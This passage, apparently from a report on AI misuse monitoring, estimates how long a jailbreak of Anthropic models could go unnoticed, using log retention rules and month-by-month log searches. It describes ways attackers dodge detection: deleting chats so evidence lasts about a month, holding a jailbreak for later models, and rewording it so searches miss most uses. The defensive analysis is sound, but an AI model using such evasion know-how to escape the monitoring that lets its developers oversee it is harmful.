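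Unflagged conversations are the bigger gap. When consumers delete their chats, Anthropic removes them from its storage within 30 days, so an attacker who deletes each conversation leaves about a month of evidence, however long the company would otherwise have kept it. The 30-day rule that Anthropic introduced for business customers in June 2026 is much better suited to catching best-of-N attacks than to tracing a technique to its first use.

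An attacker who saves a jailbreak for a better model still has to check now and then that it works, perhaps once per release. Old logs might therefore contain a few test requests from long before any harm. These could help identify the attacker, but counting them as the first harmful use would greatly exaggerate how long undetected use had lasted.

When a developer has found a specific jailbreak, its own logs should soon matter more than any average lifetime. It can search them backwards a month at a time, stopping at the model's release if the technique works only on that model. Before the search gets that far, a month with no matches is evidence that the jailbreak was not in use, provided the search recognises it reliably. An attacker who uses the jailbreak 50 times a year, at random times, has only a 2% chance of not using it in a given month. But if the technique is easy to reword and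 the search recognises only one use in five, the chance of finding nothing in a month when the attacker is active is 44%, so the developer should search further back.
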